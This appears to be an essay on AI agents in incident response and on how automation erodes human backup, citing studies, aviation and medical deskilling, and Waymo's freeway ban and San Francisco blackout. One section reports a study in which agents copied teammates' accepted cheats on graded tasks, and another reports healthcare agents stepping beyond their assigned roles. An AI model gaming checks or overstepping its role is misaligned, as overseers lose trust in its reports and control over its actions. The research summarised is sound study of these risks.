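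Lorin Hochstein argues that the companies selling agents for incident response have neglected to help responders work together. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, a February 2026 post on Surfing Complexity, he says their products try only to diagnose and repair faults.

Hochstein's argument begins with *fixation*, in which a responder settles on one explanation of an outage and keeps pursuing it although it leads nowhere. People often do this, and so do AI coding tools, but a person is usually watching the tools and can redirect them. Hochstein expects future agents to fixate less, but is convinced that no single agent will ever avoid it entirely. He also calls incident response "a 100% game", because a company has to recover from every outage. If an agent working alone could handle 95% of 200 outages a year, ten would remain, and they would probably include the hardest.

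Serious incidents therefore need several responders with different perspectives. Sometimes one of them need only ask how the others know that the problem isn't something else. Responders also need one another's knowledge. For example, the engineers who run an overloaded database can see that the pattern of requests has changed, but only the team whose program sends the requests can explain why.

People or agents can act together only if they have *common ground*, a shared, current understanding of the situation. Incident responders have to know how badly customers are affected, which explanations are still possible, who is investigating each one, and what others have just changed. In a large incident, an incident manager works continuously to keep everyone up to date. An agent can summarise the situation for someone who has just joined, but the summary is soon out of date. To do the manager's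 job, the agent would have to notice when a responder was struggling or had missed something, and step in without being asked.

A reader's comment under the post describes what happens without common ground. An agent changes a setting to fix a fault, something else changes it back because the new setting broke another service, and the cycle repeats. Woods calls this working at cross-purposes. Google's control layer would prevent some of it by checking whether another action is under way, but neither party would learn from that check why the other made its change.

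Hochstein said only that he had not heard of any product that did this work, and Vibranium Labs, a company that also commented, says it is building one. Existing products may therefore catch up quickly, but his claim about fixation is more durable.

### Would more copies cure fixation?

Single agents do fixate, as they did in many of the failed runs in Tian and colleagues' test. Those runs don't show that fixation is inherent, and "fixation" refers to two different problems.

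Sometimes an agent fixates because of what has happened in one run. It forms a wrong explanation early, and everything it does next is added to the text it is working from, which shapes how it reads new evidence. A second copy of the same model, given only the logs, starts without this history and may well find the right cause, so using more copies is an effective and easy fix for this kind of fixation. The original agent could even recover on its own if something prompted it to discard its notes and start again.

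The other kind comes from the model. If training has left it unable to recognise a certain fault, every copy will miss that fault however often it starts afresh, which is why extra copies added so little in the earlier calculation. Models from different developers should help more, though they may have learned from much of the same text, while a person with experience of the particular system has learned from working with it.

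Hochstein mentions a technique, *perspective-based reading*, that might make even identical copies more useful. Reviewers of the same document each take a different role, such as user, designer or tester, because each role tends to reveal different defects. A company could similarly tell one copy to assume that the network is at fault, another to suspect the latest release, and a third to look for evidence against both. This would widen the search, but it can't produce a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

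Copies that see each other's work may also lose what independence they had. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

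The habit also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

Vaid's agents were copying cheats, and they might be more critical of a colleague's diagnosis. Copying is also useful when the thing copied is a good repair. But the results make it hard to assume that agents sharing a record will correct one another. They also reveal a difficulty in Hochstein's recipe, since different perspectives require some independence and common ground requires sharing. A sensible compromise would be for each agent to write down its explanation before it sees the others', and for the agents to share everything once they start changing the system.

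### People and language models under disruption

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared how groups of people and groups of language-model agents cope together when something keeps going wrong. The study used a computer game in which players pick apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more are left on the tree, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. Each player aims to collect as many apples as possible, so everyone has a reason to overpick.

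The researchers disrupted the games in two ways. They included a program in the group that picked apples constantly without regard for the trees. They also caused one, two or three sudden losses per game, in which each apple on any tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing. These combinations gave nine scenarios, which the groups played in order of difficulty. The agents ran on GPT-4, received the scene as a written description, and answered 20 questions after each scenario to build a memory of what they had learned. Some groups could communicate, the people by voice and the agents by text.

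A group's score combined four measures: apples left, trees left, how equally the players shared the harvest, and how long they went between apples. Each measure compares the disrupted game with an undisturbed baseline common to all groups, so 1 means no loss. If the four results are ρ₁ to ρ₄, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

4 / (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + 1/ρ₃ + 1/ρ₄)

This kind of average gives extra weight to the weakest result, so players can't make up for a ruined orchard by sharing the last apples fairly. A group that scored 1 on three measures and 0.25 on the number of trees would get 0.57, compared with an ordinary average of 0.81.

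People scored higher than the agents across the disruption settings, and people's scores stayed fairly steady as the losses grew. The agents' scores fell sharply when they couldn't communicate. Communication helped the agents considerably in the intermediate scenarios, but they still did badly in the worst ones. It made only a modest difference for people.

The people then played a version four times as long, with slower regrowth. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario, and about 60% of the trees survived. The agents did not play this version, but they had emptied the orchard within 250 steps even in the easier game.

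The people seem to have done better largely because they tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while the agents took it. In this game, persisting more at the assigned goal of collecting apples would have made the outcome worse for everyone.

In their messages, both groups mostly reported what they could see and spent little time making agreements. But people asked more questions, and agents more often announced what they were about to do. Announcements help others avoid collisions, but questions also show what the asker doesn't know, which an incident manager would need to find out.

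GPT-4 was already an old model when the study appeared, and its agents had to play a visual game from text. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that other language-model agents may share these weaknesses, but testing one model can't establish that. The study is less useful as evidence about the agents of late 2026 than as evidence that a group's resilience can be measured and that people and agents can face the same disruption.

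### When agents turn to people

*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) used newer models to study what agents do when they run out of their own solutions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each worked through 12 simulated healthcare tasks five times, for a total of 120 runs. The tasks included registering patients in an emergency department, tracking therapy in long-term rehabilitation, and monitoring people overnight in a sleep clinic.

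Each run had three increasingly difficult stages. At each stage, the agent learned of a new technical fault, a new patient problem and a new staffing or queue problem, while the earlier problems remained unsolved. It then wrote a plan of action and a separate assessment of the situation. The table shows how many of the 120 plans had each feature.

| Feature of the plan | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
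| Some support from people | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| People must complete the core of the task | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| An urgent request for help | 0 | 61 | 102 |
| A statement of the agent's own limits | 8 | 19 | 34 |

At the light stage, 104 plans contained a concrete fallback that still advanced the original task, such as retrying or using another route. At the heavy stage only 31 did, while the number of plans that changed or suspended the task or its priorities rose from 5 to 115. One agent that could not register a patient normally took the name verbally and stored it locally for staff to pick up. These agents evidently did not stick to an outdated approach.

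The study's design accounts for some of the shift towards people. Bai and colleagues gave the agent fewer resources and fewer ways to recover in the later stages, and an agent with no options left can do little except call someone. The agents also only described what they would do. They had no tools, and no busy nurse had to deal with their requests. Bai and colleagues did not compare the agents with human staff, who might have called for help just as often.

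Asking for help can be the right thing for an agent to do, as it can be for people. Woods's overloaded emergency team would not have deserved more credit if it had refused to borrow staff. An agent that recognises its limits early can also do something that MCAS could not. But if a hospital replaces a member of staff with an agent that passes every difficult case to the remaining staff, the adaptive capacity still comes from people.

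Whether a request for human support is a good adaptation depends on when it comes and what it contains. Bai and colleagues say that a proper handover needs a specific recipient, a concrete request, the evidence so far, a continuing duty for the agent, and confirmation that the recipient has taken over. All 120 plans at the heavy stage involved human support, but only 62 directed a concrete request to an identifiable role or team.

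Vague requests from agents make more work for the person who receives them. Suppose agents on a ward send one nurse 12 requests an hour. If each request explains what is wrong and what the agent has tried, and takes four minutes to handle, the nurse spends 48 minutes of the hour on them. If the nurse has to work this out and each request takes ten minutes, the nurse is saturated, with two hours of work arriving every hour.

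Agents can also ask too little. In 49 of the plans at the heavy stage, the agent went beyond its nominal role. One registration agent told a patient with a bleeding hand to press firmly on the bandage and keep the hand raised. Most people would want a receptionist to give such ordinary first-aid advice, but it could be dangerous for an agent to advise on something it understood less well. Bai and colleagues recorded only that agents stepped outside their roles and did not judge whether they were right to.

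They let the people who do and receive the work decide how far an agent may go before it must call someone. This division of labour is reasonable, but it assumes that someone who has the time and still knows how to do the job will be there to answer.

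## What is lost when people are taken out

An agent that passes its hardest cases to people depends on somebody who can still solve them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes this difficult, because operators keep the tasks that designers could not automate but lose the everyday practice that made those tasks manageable.

If an agent handled all but the ten hardest of a company's 200 outages a year, as in the earlier example, four engineers who used to handle 50 each would handle two or three each.

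Reed, who manages incident response at the company Chime, applies Bainbridge's list to software in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*. People can invent a new strategy only if they know the system well, and much of that knowledge comes from working on it. Companies also put engineers on call for their expertise and then tell them to follow the runbook.

The loss may take years to appear. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would not have the skills that come from doing so. Engineers who supervise AI agents today are in the same position as that first generation, since most of them learned by fixing outages themselves. A successful trial in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how good the human backup will be in 2036.

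Automation can also hide a problem until it is large. Reed describes an autopilot that keeps an aircraft straight despite a fault in the rudder. As the fault grows, the autopilot corrects more, so the flight still looks normal to the pilots. When the correction reaches its limit, the autopilot switches off and the aircraft veers violently to one side. The pilots then have to regain control without having seen the problem develop.

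Bainbridge assumed that people would remain the fallback. If agents could also handle the ten hard outages, it would matter much less that the engineers had forgotten how. Reed adds some newer ironies from the researcher Mica Endsley. The first, that AI handles novel problems badly, is less true than it was. But others get worse as AI improves, because people watch a system less closely when it is usually right and find it harder to tell when it is wrong. Engineers knew which tasks the designer of older automation had left to them, but an agent leaves them whatever it fails at, and they won't be called if it doesn't detect the failure.

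### How much skill people lose

Airline pilots have had this problem for decades. The FAA has estimated that crews use automation for 90% of flight time. At a conference that the Flight Safety Foundation reported on, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to handle malfunctions by flying manually, but normally has them use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. Woods replied that specialists had identified the issue in 1996.

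According to Claims Journal (2013), a report on cockpit automation found that pilots had particular difficulty with failures that no checklist fully covered, where the crew has to adapt.

Some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. This is worrying because somebody has to notice that something is wrong before they can rescue the situation.

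The best-known study involving AI, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It looked only at colonoscopies that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

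This looks like a rapid loss of skill among 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed. Colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection was also only about 25% in the examinations that used the software, which is lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. If they had lost only the skill that the software replaces, the software should have made up for most of the loss.

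The centres also used the date to decide which examinations would have AI, so doctors still did nearly half of them without it. If AI did cause the decline, regular unassisted practice was not enough to prevent it. The doctors may have kept the skill but become less attentive.

### When automation misbehaves

People's skills matter partly because automation creates problems that somebody has to solve. *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They traced how mismatches between the crew, the automation and the actual situation developed and were resolved.

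Sometimes the automation overrode the crew as they tried to fix a worsening problem. In other cases, one automated system compensated for another that was malfunctioning, which could put the aircraft into an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Safeguards failed too, and a missed alert could delay the diagnosis or a false one could prompt the wrong action. Control could also pass to the crew late and all at once, as with Reed's autopilot.

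Crews were central to resolving these situations, largely by changing which automated systems were on and what each one controlled. Doing this requires understanding how the systems affect each other, which is hard to learn from watching them work.

Like the accidents that Sarter and colleagues chose, these eighteen events can't show how often crews succeed. They also leave out the uneventful flights on which automation corrected a pilot. The study is more useful as a list of what a replacement for the crew would have to do. A second automated system could reconfigure the first in the crew's place, but the findings suggest that each added layer creates new connections through which a fault can spread.

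### How spare capacity disappears

Woods doubts that automation will leave people with more time for surprises, although in principle it could. He bases this on what he calls the *law of stretched systems*: when an improvement frees some capacity, organisations soon use it to produce more or work faster, until the system is again running close to its limit. In *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, he connects this with brittleness, arguing that people's adaptations keep the system working but can contribute to a later collapse if nobody manages them.

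Suppose four engineers spend 40 hours a week between them on outages, which is all the time they have for this work. An agent halves the time each outage takes, so they now need only 20 hours. The company could keep the other 20 in reserve, but it releases twice as many changes instead, outages double, and the engineers are back to 40 hours. Customers get new features sooner, and in an ordinary week nothing seems wrong. But if the agent stops working, the engineers, who could handle every outage themselves before it arrived, have 80 hours of work a week and only 40 hours to do it in.

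Reed already sees something like this. AI has affected Reed's own work mainly by causing more incidents, because engineers are producing more code. This is one person's impression, and "law" is a strong word for a tendency that managers can resist, as fire commanders do by keeping crews in reserve.

### Learning less from each incident

Reed also collects stories from a community of engineers who study incidents. In one, a company was rewriting a service from one programming language, Java, into another, Go. The new version mishandled an unusual case, so the team asked an AI tool to translate the relevant Java code into Go. The task seemed ideal for AI because it was small and well defined.

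The team used AI because they did not know Go well, so they also struggled to review the code it wrote. The code had no automated tests, since nobody had asked for any, and it caused a second incident. The team had to release the service two or three times and spend days cleaning up. Reed estimates that the AI code made the incident two to three times longer, but admits this is impossible to prove.

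AI let the team carry on without filling this gap in knowledge, which already existed because the person who wrote the original service had left long before. Reed is confident that if the team had mentioned they were relying on AI, the incident's coordinator would have looked for somebody who knew Go.

Reed also describes an experiment by Woods and other researchers in which nurses were given AI predictions. Nurses performed 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were at their best, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. The measure evidently allowed scores below zero. Advice that is usually good can therefore make the worst cases much worse, and organisations keep people to handle those cases.

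Companies lose a further chance to learn when AI writes the report on an incident. Reed objects that AI summarises the record, while a good investigator looks for what is missing from it. One incident happened because somebody had come back from holiday, which no log would have shown. Reed concedes that rushed engineers often write poor reports too. An agent that could interview people might do better than either, but the engineers would still miss what they would have learned by investigating themselves.

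### Driverless cars on ordinary days

Most of the cases so far involve people who stayed in the job and used automation, but Waymo has removed the driver from its taxis. The results on ordinary days are very good. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is 841 fewer crashes, or roughly 185 instead of about 1,026.

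In an independent comparison covering about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

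These figures are strong evidence against the view that removing people necessarily makes work less safe. Driving conditions vary constantly and drivers adapt to them, but drivers also get tired, drunk and distracted. The crash rates suggest that on ordinary days a machine gains more safety by avoiding these lapses than it loses by being less flexible.

Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. It then stopped freeway rides in all five areas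 where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the year.

Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and a list of incidents does not show who does it more often per mile. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars share their software. If one car misreads a certain kind of lane closure, the others probably will too, so it makes sense to stop them all. Once engineers have a fix, they can send it to every car, which nobody can do with human drivers.

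### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. The assistant advises the car but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

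Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Traffic signals began failing around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

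Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars stopped more than once. Waymo adds that not all the stops were at dark signals, since some cars were stuck in traffic.

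The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So they could usually handle one. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted them to a larger one. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

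*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the overload spread. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. They also had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, spending more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building.

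Slow replies explain only part of what happened. At about 2:20 pm, long before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo that was in their way. Waymo also had a warning six months before the power cut that its hotline could fail. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

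Human drivers did not keep the city moving that evening either. Police had to direct traffic, and Axios notes that two rail systems had to reduce service. But a taxi driver can pull onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass without asking anyone.

### The arithmetic of remote help

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each needs one minute of help an hour. That work would occupy about 17 people (1,000 minutes ÷ 60). If a power cut made requests for help ten times as frequent, it would occupy about 167.

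If there are still only 17 people, and each request takes only a minute to deal with, they can answer 1,020 requests an hour, or about one per car. Each car would drive for about six minutes, ask for help, and then wait more than 50 minutes for an answer. At any moment, about 90% of the fleet would be standing still.

Ordinary taxis cannot become saturated like this, because every extra car brings an extra driver. A shared pool of helpers is much cheaper and works well as long as cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once.

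Waymo's real figures are close to those in the example. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If every car was on the road, each could get at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour. If the 829 cars in the affected area had all been there at once and each had needed just over five minutes of help an hour, they would have occupied all 70 assistants and left nobody for the other cities.

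More assistants might not have cleared the streets quickly, because some robotaxis were blocking others and nobody had a view of the whole jam. A commentator for Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that somebody may need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time.

Engineers who must approve every repair that AI agents propose during a surge face the same arithmetic.

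### Weighing crashes against blackouts

Waymo's cars can injure fewer people than human drivers on ordinary days and still cope worse with a rare disruption that affects the whole fleet. Crash figures are not enough to compare how well they cope, because they leave out problems such as delayed ambulances.

By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. At the four million miles a week the company reported in February, that is about 12 a week, or more than 600 a year. Blackouts and similar events would have to cause a great deal of harm to cancel this out, and the city's account of 20 December describes nothing near that much. Even if Waymo's estimate were double the true number, the benefit would still far outweigh the harm.

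The balance could change as fleets grow. The city worries less about that evening than about a fleet several times larger during an earthquake, when cars might block evacuation routes or the way to a fire. Nobody knows how much harm that would do, and a long record of safe driving in ordinary conditions doesn't help to estimate it. The harm can also fall on people who have never used a robotaxi, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

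A city can have the lower crash rate and also require the company to prepare for disasters, so the everyday record is not a reason to go without reserves.

### What might preserve the capacity

Waymo first reduced how much help its cars need. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that the cars request fewer confirmations, and staff get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. This is probably more effective than hiring 150 extra people to be on standby for a power cut. But it turns only one particular surprise into a foreseen disturbance. If an earthquake damaged the phone network, for example, a car might be unable to request help at all.

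An organisation can also scale back operations earlier. Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after requests surged, and nearly six hours after the first signals failed. If it had begun parking cars in the early afternoon, far fewer would have been on the road when help ran short. This would follow Woods's advice to adapt before saturation, but it means giving up fares on many afternoons when the problem doesn't get worse.

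Some surprises will still need people in reserve. A company can avoid keeping them all idle by training staff from other departments to help in a surge, much as hospitals in Taiwan called in surgeons after the explosion. The law of stretched systems suggests that a company will be tempted to let this reserve shrink relative to its workload. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a fleet, and exercises to test them. These requirements would make the reserve harder to cut. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about remote assistance, also wants much stricter safeguards for cars with no driver on board.

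The usual proposal for maintaining skills is to practise without automation. Reed recommends simulations and "game days", on which engineers deliberately break a system and practise repairing it. The evidence is mixed. The Polish doctors' results got worse even though they regularly worked without AI. In the flight simulator study, pilots' ability to think through a manual flight seemed to depend on how actively they stayed involved while the automation was flying. That suggests practising diagnosis as well as manual control, and giving people something to do besides watching the automation.

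When automation has to give up control, it should do so gradually. The autopilot could show the pilots how much correction it is applying, so that they notice the rudder fault while they still have time to think. Similarly, before an AI agent gets stuck, it could report that it has ruled out two explanations and has few others left. Reed also favours AI that explains the evidence without recommending an action, because in the experiment with nurses this appeared to do less damage when the AI was wrong. Woods, however, lists among the findings on AI assistance that explanations did not improve joint performance.

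Companies can also hand over the work gradually, as Google does with its levels of autonomy. But those levels depend on how well the agent performs, and nobody checks whether the engineers are getting worse. A company could measure that by switching its agents off for a few planned hours every quarter and timing its engineers as they repair faults they have not seen before. If they take twice as long as they did a year earlier, the company has time to retrain them or let them keep more of the work.
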